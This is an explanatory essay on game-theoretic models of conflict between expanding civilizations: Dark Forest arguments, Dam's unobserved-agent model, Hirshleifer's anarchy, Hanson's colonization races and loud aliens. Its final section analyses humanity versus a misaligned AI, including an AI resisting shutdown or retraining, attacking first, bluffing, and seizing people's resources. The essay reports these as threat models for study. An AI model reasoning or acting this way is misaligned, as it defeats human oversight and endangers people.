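A civilization that has found one neighbour may have missed others. Chao Yu's *The Dark Forest rule* (2015), which Dam quotes, revises the Dark Forest argument to account for this possibility. More advanced civilizations might see an attack and come looking for the attacker, just as other hunters might search for a hunter who fires in a forest. Yu concludes that a civilization that discovers another should not contact, watch or destroy it.

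We can estimate the size of this effect using Ou's game, where strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and a civilization should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 34 per cent likely. If every strike also carried a separate 10 per cent chance that a hidden witness destroys the striker, the threshold would rise to about 46 per cent, and with a 50 per cent chance it would rise to about 91 per cent. Yu's conclusion therefore depends on witnesses being likely both to notice a strike and to respond to it.

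In response to the two-player trap described by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, Jebari and Asker argue that a nearby civilization would be evidence of many others. If there are many and none has attacked humanity, something may be restraining them. If each side therefore assumes that the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap.

Finding one neighbouring civilization is fairly strong evidence that there are many. Suppose humanity thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one star in a thousand has a civilization, and a 90 per cent chance that only one in a million does. Finding a civilization among the nearest hundred stars is almost a thousand times more likely in the first case, so it should raise the probability of that case from 10 to about 99 per cent. The evidence is weaker if civilizations come in clusters, for instance because life spread from one star to the next, since humanity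 and its neighbour might then be nearly alone.

Even if there are many civilizations, the inference that they are showing restraint is weaker. They may not have noticed humanity, or their weapons may still be on the way. Humans have sent out strong radio signals for only about a century, so a civilization more than about 50 light-years away could not yet have heard them and hit Earth in response. Earth's survival is stronger evidence of restraint if its atmosphere, which has shown signs of life for far longer, had already made it conspicuous. Even then, only survivors can consider the question, so they may underestimate how common attacks are.

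The reason civilizations hold back also matters. If they do so because witnesses punish attackers, humanity has a reason to hold back too, but if they do so only because attacks take too many resources, a neighbour that finds a less demanding weapon may not stay peaceful. Jebari and Asker do not specify which reason applies. Their argument gives both sides some reason to think an attack less likely, but in the valley game where a surprise attack was ruinous, a side would have to put the chance of attack below one in six before holding was the better choice.

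### Dam's model of an incomplete list

Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike a located neighbour. Ten, including the models of Konrad, Che and colleagues, and Baliga and colleagues, assume that every agent who matters is already known. The other six include unobserved agents, but only in games where responses are instant, in simulations, or in arguments without a formal model. Dam chose these works for their relevance to the question, so the count is weak evidence about the wider literature.

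Dam uses his own model to examine when the two-player answer still holds if there may be players not yet detected. Time runs in steps, each long enough for a nearby agent to reply. An agent that has located a neighbour commits to striking until the neighbour is gone, collaborating, or doing neither. It cares only about survival, which Dam measures as the expected number of steps that begin while the agent still exists.

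Agents that an expanding agent has not detected may attack it, destroy its neighbour or help it survive. Their response may also depend on what it does. Distant agents take longer to respond because nothing travels faster than light. But the expanding agent can never be certain that it has detected every agent nearby, and no attack is certain to succeed or fail.

Suppose North has located South and knows that South will attack in every step after the first. In a step without an attack, North survives with probability 0.9. Each attack by South destroys North with probability 0.99, and each strike by North destroys South with probability 0.9. If nobody else acts, North's chances of survival are as follows.

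| Start of | If North strikes | If North does neither |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1 | 1 |
| Second step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third step | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Expected number of steps | 2.63 | 1.91 |

Striking first gains North about 0.722 steps. But suppose an unobserved West destroys South during the first step, before South can attack. West then protects North if North did nothing, and attacks North if North struck. If West almost always succeeds, North can expect about 2.8 steps after doing nothing and 1.9 after striking, so striking loses it about 0.9 steps.

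Let w be the probability North gives to this second situation, and 1 − w the probability that nobody else acts. Striking is better on average if 0.722(1 − w) is greater than 0.9w, that is, when w is below 0.445. Dam proves that unobserved agents cannot weaken the case for striking more than they do in this situation. Striking therefore remains North's better choice if the chance that any of them acts is at most 0.445, whatever else North believes about them. Above that figure, doing nothing is better under some beliefs.

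### Why the threshold is always below one half

The general threshold is m/(m + a(n − 1)), where m is the advantage of the better course when nobody else acts, a is the chance of getting through a step without an attack, and n is the number of steps after the first.

Every course not known to be fatal gives the agent more than 1 + a steps, because the agent exists at the start, reaches the second step with probability a, and has some chance of reaching the third. No course can give more than 1 + a + a(n − 1), which would require certain survival from the second step on. The advantage m is the difference between two numbers in this range, so it is smaller than the range's width, a(n − 1). Unobserved agents may help after one course and attack after the other, which can reverse the comparison by almost the full width. The threshold is therefore less than one half.

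This applies equally to striking, collaborating, and doing neither. Dam makes an exception for an agent that knows every other option would destroy it, because then no unobserved agent can make an alternative better.

For the known aggressor, the threshold falls from 0.445 over two later steps to 0.398 over six and 0.039 over two hundred. Over two hundred steps, removing South gains North only about 7.3 steps, because North would probably die of something else soon afterward. A helper that made North almost certain to survive could gain it about 179 steps. The threshold is so low because the calculation includes the possibility of a helper this powerful.

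### Without help or quick replies

If unobserved agents can attack but not help, the thresholds over two, six and two hundred later steps become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474. They stay below one half for striking and for doing neither, but hardly change with the number of later steps. Collaboration gains more, because without outside helpers a reliable partner becomes North's main source of safety. With such a partner and sixty later steps, collaboration's threshold against doing neither rises from 0.459 to 0.85.

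Slow replies also make the two-player answer more dependable. The table gives the threshold for striking the known aggressor over six later steps.

| Earliest step after the first in which a reply can land | Unobserved agents may help | They cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.849 |

A late reply leaves less time to reward or punish North. If no reply can arrive before the third of these later steps, striking is the better choice even when there is a 50% chance that somebody else acts. But this assumes that no unobserved agent is close enough to reply sooner, which North cannot know.

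Agents that never respond to North's choice can still affect the comparison. In another of Dam's examples, South attacks once whatever North does, then keeps attacking only if North has struck it. North can expect to survive 3.56 of the six later steps if it does nothing and 3.34 if it strikes. If a hidden attacker also has a 50% chance of destroying North in each later step from the second on, regardless of North's choice, the figures become 2.62 and 2.65. Striking is now slightly better because it gives some protection against South's early attack, and North is less likely to survive long enough to face the later attacks that striking makes likely.

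For this reason, if unobserved agents neither help nor reply, North can know that one course is at least as good as another only if this also holds over every shorter period, no matter how unobserved agents might remove South. If they may reply quickly, North cannot know that striking is better than doing nothing, even against an agent that is certain to attack. It can only judge that striking is better on average.

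### How a strike can turn away a stronger attacker

A strike can provoke unobserved agents or reveal the striker to them, but Dam's displacement result shows that it does not always make them more dangerous. Two hidden attackers, one strong and one weak, can each attack once. The strong one has already located North. The weak one will find North only if North reveals itself by striking South, which in this example is harmless.

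If North does nothing, the strong attacker values attacking it at 0.891 and its best alternative at 0.847, so it attacks North. On average, North is still there at the start of only 1.97 of the seven steps. If North strikes, the weak attacker finds it and attacks first, with a 10 per cent chance of success. The strong attacker is then less likely to find North still there, so the value of attacking it falls to 0.803. The strong attacker attacks elsewhere instead, and North's average rises to 4.87 steps.

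The weak attacker made North a less promising target for the strong attacker. This was not deterrence by North, because the strong attacker had nothing to fear from it. The example depends on a narrow coincidence, in which the strong attacker's alternative is worth between 0.803 and 0.891 and the weak attack lands first. It shows that a strike can have this effect, but gives no reason to expect it in any particular case.

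### What the threshold leaves open

Dam makes no recommendation based on these results. Up to his threshold, the two-player answer is safe whatever an agent believes about the agents it has not observed. That answer may still be right above the threshold. Suppose North thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an unobserved agent acts, made up of 20 per cent for the worst case, in which striking loses 0.9 steps, and 40 per cent for cases in which both courses turn out equally well. If no unobserved agent acts, striking the known aggressor gains 0.722 steps. On average, striking still gains North 0.4 × 0.722 − 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.11 steps.

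The model permits almost any belief about unobserved agents, including that they reward strikers and punish everyone else. With such beliefs, the argument that undermines a case for striking also undermines a case for restraint. The model includes no reason for an unobserved agent to help anyone, though the lowest thresholds result from such help. In the model, North also places no value on South's survival, and it loses nothing by striking unless it has observed that the strike itself would destroy it.

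Deciding whether to strike requires some evidence or argument about how unobserved agents would respond. In Yu's account, witnesses hunt down attackers, which favours restraint. In Tan's simulation, as Dam describes it, an attack makes nearby observers more hostile, but the attacker considers only its target when deciding whether to strike, so it overlooks this added danger.

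## Expansion over the long run

If many agents keep growing and meeting for centuries, one may end up with everything, their borders may settle, or they may keep fighting indefinitely. In space, they may also all stay silent because expanding attracts attack. Each of these outcomes follows from some model, and which one occurs depends largely on whether an advantage, once gained, tends to grow or shrink.

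### How decisive fighting must be

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He considered it a fragile kind of order. Each contestant divides its effort between working the land it holds and fighting over land.

The outcome depends largely on how decisive fighting is, which economists represent by a number, m. If North puts effort F(N) into fighting and South puts in F(S), the land divides in the ratio

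North's land / South's land = (F(N) / F(S))^m.

When m is 1, shares of land match shares of effort, as assumed in the earlier calculation of growth and the odds of winning. When m is below 1, twice the effort brings less than twice the land.

Suppose both settlements spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, so that a side with twice the land fights with twice the effort. The table shows North's lead over several rounds of fighting.

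| Decisiveness (m) | North's land relative to South's at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

If m is below 1, a lead shrinks and the border settles near the middle. Even a tiny lead grows when m is above 1, until one side has practically everything. Strong defences probably keep m low, while a weapon that reliably destroys whole planets would raise it.

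Hirshleifer's other condition for lasting anarchy is that contestants earn enough to survive. When fighting is more decisive, each side has reason to spend more on it, leaving less for farming. Suppose the valley yields 100 units if nobody fights, and each settlement chooses the level of fighting that is best for itself, knowing that any land it wins also adds to its strength. Two equal settlements then each spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, where m is the decisiveness of fighting.

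| Decisiveness (m) | Share of resources spent on fighting | Harvest of each settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 17 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 5 |

If a settlement needs a harvest of 10 to survive, anarchy breaks down once m passes about 0.89, even though neither side could have conquered the other. Crowding has a similar effect. With ten settlements in the same valley and m at 0.5, each spends 47 per cent of its resources on fighting and harvests only about 5. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy may then give way to an organized hierarchy or to "amorphy", his term for a complete lack of form.

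The formula itself makes disarmament impossible, because if South has no weapons, North can take the whole valley with a single gun. In an earlier paper on such formulas, Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw and proposed using the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. An unarmed side then keeps part of its land, so mutual peace and the submission of one side can both be equilibria. This version may better describe neighbours separated by light years, since a small force could hardly occupy everything an unarmed civilization owns.

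### How long one power stays on top

*Conflict, evolution, hegemony, and the power of the state* (Levine and Modica, 2013) models societies that compete through conflict, where more powerful states have the advantage. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards hegemony, in which a single state dominates.

An invented example shows the reason. Two states share ten provinces, and one province on their border changes hands every year. When one state has all ten, it rules alone until a revolt takes a province from it, after 20 years on average. The rebels then form the second state, and the contest resumes.

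| Who tends to win the next province | Average time until one state again holds all ten | Share of all years with a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The larger state, with a probability equal to its share of the land | 1.3 years | 94% |
| Either state, with equal probability | 9 years | 69% |
| The smaller state, with a probability equal to the larger one's share of the land | 511 years | 4% |

No hegemony is permanent here, but in the top row a new one forms almost immediately. In the bottom row, outsiders might be helping whichever side is losing. The two states then keep taking provinces from each other for centuries, and neither comes close to winning.

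Hegemons need not govern well, because conflict favors the states best at taking and holding land, regardless of how well their people live. Levine and Modica found that, in a simple version of their model, hegemonies are "extractive", with inefficiently high taxes, high pay for officials and low welfare for everyone else.

In a later paper, Levine and Modica (2016) found that without outside intervention, peace generally comes when the weaker side is defeated. Strong enough intervention can produce what they call a "hot peace", in which the strong do not dominate the weak, but they warn that intervention often just prolongs the war. An outsider that wants a quick end to the fighting should therefore stay out, while one that wants the weaker side to survive has to intervene heavily.

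These results concern who wins wars. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024), in *Conflict Initiation Function Shapes the Evolution of Persistent Outcomes in Group Conflict*, show that the outcome also depends on how power affects who starts them. In the middle row of the table, for example, states might fight only one year in ten when each holds at least four provinces, because neither is confident of winning. They then spend much longer in that balanced position, and the share of years with a single ruler falls from 69 to 36 per cent, even though each state's chance of winning any fight is unchanged.

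### When the fighting continues

War can continue indefinitely only if new agents replace the losers. Growth can supply them by bringing more agents within reach of the existing ones.

*When does a Dark Forest emerge?* (Tan, 2026) uses an agent-based simulation, in which each agent has its own rules of behaviour and they all interact. As Dam describes it, civilizations enter and leave the simulation over time. Tan assumed that observers become more hostile after an attack, rather than deriving this from what they would gain. The simulation can therefore show what follows if attacks alarm witnesses, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

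How far hostility spreads depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes. If the average is 0.5, one attack leads to an average of two in total, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 1 or more the chain may continue until few civilizations are left.

New arrivals can then keep the war going. Suppose one new civilization appears each century, and every pair within reach has a 1 per cent chance per century of a war that destroys one of them. The population grows to about 15, at which point wars destroy one civilization a century on average. If each pair becomes twice as likely to fight, the population settles at 10 or 11 instead, but there is still an average of one war a century, because in the long run civilizations must disappear as fast as they appear.

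### Racing to empty stars

Expanding agents can also compete without fighting, by reaching unoccupied territory first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Each "seed" grows into a colony, which uses local resources to build more seeds and launches them further out. Nobody can enforce property rights over stars that are still empty.

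Hanson argues that under these conditions, a selection effect determines how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever their ancestors wanted. Only those that maintain the highest sustainable average speed stay near the edge. Suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light between stars 10 light years apart. Colonists who stop for 20 years at each star advance at a quarter of the speed of light, and those who stop for 5 years advance at two-fifths. After 10,000 years, the slower group is 1,500 light years behind and finds every new star already taken.

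Colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* gain by being early, and they do not fight each other. Attacking a neighbour would probably slow the attacker down. The damage comes from the resources they consume for speed. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects the same competition to produce ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys.

The argument depends on the frontier being lawless, an assumption Hanson discussed online with the computer engineer Wei Dai in March 1998. If property rights had any effect, they would slow the wave and tempt some colonists to move ahead of it. Hanson called these colonists "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the legal date. He replied that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because they would already be travelling at about the greatest sustainable speed.

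Dai also suggested that competing regions would concentrate their resources at their borders and might leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but agreed that someone would have to build a model to find out. Dai's suggestion matters for war because resources would be most concentrated where rivals meet.

Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and might therefore produce different behaviour. If each journey covers 1,000 light years at half the speed of light, stopping for 5 years instead of 20 raises the average speed by less than 1 per cent. Journeys this long would allow only about five generations in 10,000 years, compared with several hundred for short hops.

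Ten years after the original paper, Hanson (2008) treated coordination as the main uncertainty. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but little coordination happens on larger scales, so competition determines which kinds of behaviour survive. If humanity's descendants could coordinate during the crucial period, they could choose to expand more slowly and with less waste. But one group that left early and refused to take part might spoil the arrangement.

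### Where expanding civilizations meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of a frontier to whole civilizations. A "loud" civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed and visibly changes the regions it controls. It lasts until another loud civilization displaces it. No new loud civilization can arise inside a region that another already controls.

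The model has three parameters, all estimated from evidence:

- Evolution probably had to get through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce advanced life. With n such steps, the chance that a loud civilization has appeared in a given region rises as time to the power n. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate, so doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64.
- Humanity's present date serves as a typical starting date for a loud civilization, which fixes how often they arise.
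- Humans see no large alien regions in the sky. If loud civilizations spread slowly, many would be visible long before they arrived, so they must expand at more than half the speed of light.

They offer the model to explain why humans appeared so early, even though many stars will last far longer than the Sun. If loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, life like ours had to arise before then. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

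Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what civilizations do after they meet, and mention both war and peaceful borders as possibilities. They let each civilization keep its territory only to draw examples and estimate final sizes, so their pictures of the universe divided into coloured regions are not predictions of stable borders. Their estimates of when civilizations arise and meet do not depend on peace, but the number of galaxies each one finally holds does.

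In the simulations, neighbours are also often very unequal, with the earliest civilizations usually holding the most space and latecomers filling the gaps between them. If fighting at that scale were decisive enough for m to exceed 1, the early civilizations would absorb the late ones, leaving fewer and larger powers than the pictures show.

### What it costs to stop and arm

Two agents, North and South, start 1,000 light years apart and expand towards each other, each at half the speed of light. They meet after 1,000 years, and each holds 500 light years of the line between them. If South first spends 200 years building weapons, North covers 100 light years before South sets out. They split the remaining 900 equally and meet after 1,100 years, when North holds 550 light years and South 450.

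South loses 50 light years, half the distance it could have covered during the 200-year delay, because North's frontier also has to travel further before the two meet. In general, the loss is half the delay multiplied by the speed of expansion. At 90 per cent of light speed, South would lose 90 light years from the same delay.

If North and South have no other neighbours, both can delay by 200 years and still get 500 each, so they lose no territory by arming. Most expanding agents, however, have neighbours on more than one side. Suppose each also has a peaceful neighbour 1,000 light years away in the opposite direction. This neighbour expands without stopping and is too well defended to be pushed back. Between North and South, an armed agent can push an unarmed one back by 150 light years, while two armed agents keep the border where they met. The table gives the total light years each holds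 in both directions, with North's listed first.

| | South expands at once | South arms first |
|---|---|---|
| North expands at once | 1,000, 1,000 | 900, 1,050 |
| North arms first | 1,050, 900 | 950, 950 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains 50 light years by arming, whatever the other does, yet both end up with less than if neither had armed. The neighbours that kept expanding get the difference. Arming is worthwhile only if it moves the border by more than 100 light years, because the delay loses 50 on each side.

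An agent could avoid much of the delay by building weapons at home while its frontier advanced. The weapons would still have to leave by about year 444 to travel 500 light years at 90 per cent of light speed and reach the border when the frontiers meet in year 1,000. An agent that waited until it saw an armed neighbour there would be more than five centuries too late, unless its colonies could make weapons themselves.

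### Expanding or hiding

Expansion makes a civilization easier to detect, but it also spreads its people over more places than an enemy can easily destroy. A civilization that stays small to remain hidden can lose everything in one attack if it is found.

Suppose a hidden civilization has a 1 per cent chance of being found and destroyed every thousand years. An expanding one has a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in the first thousand years, but after that it is too dispersed to destroy.

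| Years from now | Chance that a hidden civilization survives | Chance that an expanding one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% |
| 22,000 | 80% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 80% |

Even an agent that cares only about survival should expand if it looks far enough ahead. This holds only if dispersal eventually makes the agent safe. If an expanding civilization faced a 2 per cent risk of complete destruction every thousand years for ever, hiding would always be better.

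Whether expanding is the better choice also depends on the agent's values. Suppose hiding is worth 1 and successful expansion is worth 100. If destruction counts as 0, expanding is better unless the chance of destruction is above 99 per cent. If destruction counts as a loss of 10,000, expanding is better only when that chance is below about 1 per cent. A mixture of civilizations with different values would therefore include some that hide and some that risk expanding.

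Andrews reports that experts find it improbable that every civilization would be frightened into hiding. *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* asks who would carry out the exterminations if they were all hiding. Hidden civilizations could do so only if they could strike without revealing themselves. If too few could, the danger that justified hiding would disappear, and some civilization would gain by expanding.

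Hunters would also have to act early. About 2,000 stars lie within 50 light years of the Sun, and roughly 2 million within 500. A civilization that settled every star it reached and spread at half the speed of light would grow from about 2,000 stars to roughly 2 million in 900 years.

A hunter that waits for the expansion to begin may be too late to stop it at its source. Suppose the hunter lives 200 light years from the expanding civilization's home world. It sees the first ships 200 years after they leave, and its fastest possible weapon needs another 200 years to reach the home world. By then the frontier, moving at half the speed of light, has arrived at the hunter's star. The same is true at any distance, so a civilization that expands at more than half the speed of light reaches an observer before the observer can hit its home world in response. To prevent this, the hunter would have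 to launch its strike before the expansion began, on evidence such as early radio signals. Hiding would not save the hunter either if the arriving colonists settled every star they came to.

Hanson and colleagues also calculated that, at their middle estimate, we should expect another civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one. We should expect one to be active now only if the ratio exceeds 10 million to one, assuming each quiet civilization lasts a million years. So if hidden neighbours explain the silence, almost no civilization ever chooses to expand, and the simpler explanation is that there are no neighbours nearby.

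Expansion might not be visible at all. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilizations harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy are rare or absent, but argues that this does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow that alien regions might look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, astronomers could not infer from the lack of visible regions that civilizations expand quickly, but they might search for faint circular borders in the sky. Quiet expansion, if possible, would largely remove the trade-off between growth and concealment.

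Empty regions can also occur without fear or war. *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025), a project page from the European Space Agency (ESA), describes some simulations in which settlement reaches a steady state with empty gaps between populated clusters. ESA notes that research on settlement has largely left out competition between expanding populations, so nobody knows how well the gaps would last under such competition.

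### Does settling space cause war?

The philosopher Phil Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney both concluded that humanity should hold back from settling space. Torres argued in 2018 that neither government nor deterrence would work across the distances between colonies. If so, each colony would have reason to strike before another could, causing suffering on an enormous scale.

Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) begins with threats closer to Earth. The technology for steering an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it, and colonies across the solar system would be rivals able to do so. He also feared that settlers would become alien to the people they had left behind. He therefore wanted humanity to give up large-scale colonization, at least for the foreseeable future, and to use space for the benefit of Earth.

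*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the published reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Besides arguing that defence has the advantage, it warns that people could take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. It agrees with Torres that any plan for that future should consider the risk of vast suffering.

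Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Suppose every pair of colonies has a one-in-a-million chance per century of a war that destroys one of them. Ten colonies form 45 pairs, so there is a war about every two million years. A thousand colonies form almost 500,000 pairs, so there is a war about every two centuries. The chance that any given colony is destroyed in a century rises about a hundredfold, from roughly one in 200,000 to one in 2,000. But each war destroys only a thousandth of the colonies, and all of them are far less likely to be destroyed. Torres is therefore right to worry if the aim is to prevent wars and suffering, while the reply is right if the aim is for some of humanity to survive.

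The rise in danger also assumes that every colony can reach every other. If each can reach only its six nearest neighbours, the number of pairs that can reach each other grows in proportion to the number of colonies, and adding distant colonies does not make existing ones less safe. Deudney's warning is therefore strongest for the solar system, where everyone is within reach. Torres's argument requires weapons that work across interstellar distances, and colonies that fear each other enough to strike even though they may never have met.

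Torres's advice to delay as long as possible would be risky if a rival were already on its way, but under the estimates of Hanson and colleagues, the loss from waiting is small. Suppose humanity and another civilization, both expanding at half the speed of light, would meet in a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Their border would be 500 million light years from Earth. If humanity waited a million years before setting out, the border would be 250,000 light years closer. That leaves a long time to work out how colonies could live together, if everyone on Earth agrees to wait.

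## Artificial agents as players, and states racing to build them

In these games, an advanced AI system could be a player against humanity, the prize in a race between states, or a player against another AI system. Most writing on all three cases is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do and carry out long plans on its own.

### Humans and a misaligned AI

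An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that people did not want it to have. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humanity and a misaligned AI as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals.

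| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These payoffs are 1,000 times those in the first table for the valley, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker can use whatever the loser would have used, but that fighting destroys some of it. They also assume that attacking is better than being attacked and that a war between two attackers does the most damage.

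Their account of why people would attack starts from property law. An AI belongs to the company that built it, which may delete or alter it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather give the computing power to a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals after deletion, so it has reason to resist, and if it did, the state would support the company. A small attack would be dangerous for whichever side made it. An AI that killed one executive would still have to fight everyone else, and people who disabled an AI temporarily could expect it to strike back.

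A company that replaces an AI keeps the gain, but everyone shares the danger of retaliation. The company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would prefer to avoid.

The model applies to AIs within a wide range around human ability. People can reliably control much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might defeat humanity at no risk to themselves.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an assurance game or chicken might fit instead, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses an assurance game, in which humans trust the AI or strike it, and the AI cooperates or fights. An AI that would gain less by fighting than by continuing to operate will cooperate if humans trust it. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, fighting 6 and shutdown 0. The AI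 should then fight if it thinks the chance of shutdown is above 40 per cent, so visible preparations to shut it down could lead it to fight.

### Rights that make trade possible

Threatening to punish an AI for attacking does not deter it in the prisoner's dilemma, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether giving AIs rights would work better.

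They first consider a right not to be deleted, which still lets owners make the AI work almost entirely for them. In their example, an AI with this right gets 1,500 if it obeys, and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. The result is peaceful but odd, because if people became kinder and left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

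This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. The law must transfer more than 1,000 to the AI, or the AI will fight. It must take less than 2,000 from humans, or they will do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI will then attack. In general, a suitable transfer exists only if T − R is greater than P − S. If a lone attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be both more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible.

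Humans could also repeal the law. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack preventively while they still can, and the AI knows this.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which humans supply computing power and an AI supplies a cure for a cancer. Enforcement lets both sides trade safely and gain from each trade, whereas without it each would gain by taking delivery and giving nothing in return.

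Suppose trade adds the same total, G, to each side's payoff if neither attacks. Peace is then worth 3,000 + G and a lone attack is still worth 5,000, so the game becomes an assurance game once G exceeds 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade worth more than 200 a period is enough to exceed that total. If G is 5,000, a side should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 75 per cent. If G is 20,000, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.

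In this simple version, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since no contract helps a side that is about to lose everything. Rights would make peace possible and then safer, but each side would still need some assurance that the other won't attack. Rights would also make punishment useful, because an AI with property has something to lose.

### Why a bargain might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to the same conflict. He argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large, even if both sides acted rationally.

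One obstacle to a peaceful deal is disagreement about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides dispute. If humans think they would win with probability 0.7, they will demand at least 0.56 of it. If the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.6, it will demand at least 0.48. These demands add up to more than the whole, so no deal can satisfy both. If war destroys a fifth, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25.

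Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AIs, and nobody knows how well weapons designed against people would work against software. This uncertainty leads to disagreement only if the two sides estimate their chances differently. That could happen if humans and AIs reason differently from the same evidence, or if people who regard AIs as tools take victory for granted. Each side can also bluff more easily when nobody can check its claims.

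The other obstacles are commitment problems. An AI may become much stronger as developers give it more data and computing power, and it may help to improve itself. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous. In the earlier example of Powell's model, war between very patient players became certain when one side's chance of winning was due to rise by 25 percentage points. An AI whose chance would rise from 10 to 40 per cent with its next version would exceed that threshold.

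Some of the most likely deals would themselves shift power, as in the dispute over the Finnish islands. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would become weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself would make it stronger.

Goldstein also explains why a war might escalate. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war.

| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
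| Humans limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

This is an assurance game in which a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Schelling argued that human enemies limit their wars through focal points, conspicuous limits that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when they protect something on both sides. But an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

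Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to act together. This conflicts with the proposal for a territory, because a state of their own would give AIs not only borders to defend but also a government, which would help them act together.

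### Whether the players and their aims fit

Both arguments mostly treat humanity and AI as single players. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that millions of AI copies with identical goals might act as one. They add that the first AGI might discourage investment in others, which is hard to reconcile with the race they describe between companies.

Division makes promises less reliable. Suppose an AI would be safe only if 100 companies all kept a promise. If each had an independent 98 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all would is about 13 per cent. But division can also protect people, because an AI that profits from trade with humans has a reason to defend them against another AI. An attacker might then face the kind of third party that turned the valley's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

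Goldstein replies that AIs could fight without a government. They could pool money, organize strikes and eventually form protection forces, or fight a civil war inside an existing state. A war therefore does not require one unified AI, but a conflict among many groups would have different payoffs from those in the two-player table.

A growing AI might also become so capable that it no longer gains from any bargain. Salib and Goldstein respond by citing comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit even someone who is better at every task. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either inspecting a machine or doing research worth 1,000. A person needs ten hours for the inspection and charges 200. The AI gains 800 by hiring the person and doing the research, even though it could inspect the machine ten times faster.

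Trading is therefore better than having no dealings, but the AI could also take the person's resources. If the land and electricity that support the person could run a copy of the AI for one hour in that time, the copy could do the inspection and the AI would keep the other 200. If they could run it for ten hours, the gain would be far larger. Trade protects people only while its value, plus the losses and risks of fighting, exceeds the value of what an attacker would seize. As in the earlier model of strikes that eliminate a rival, a very patient AI might accept a large loss now to hold those resources permanently.

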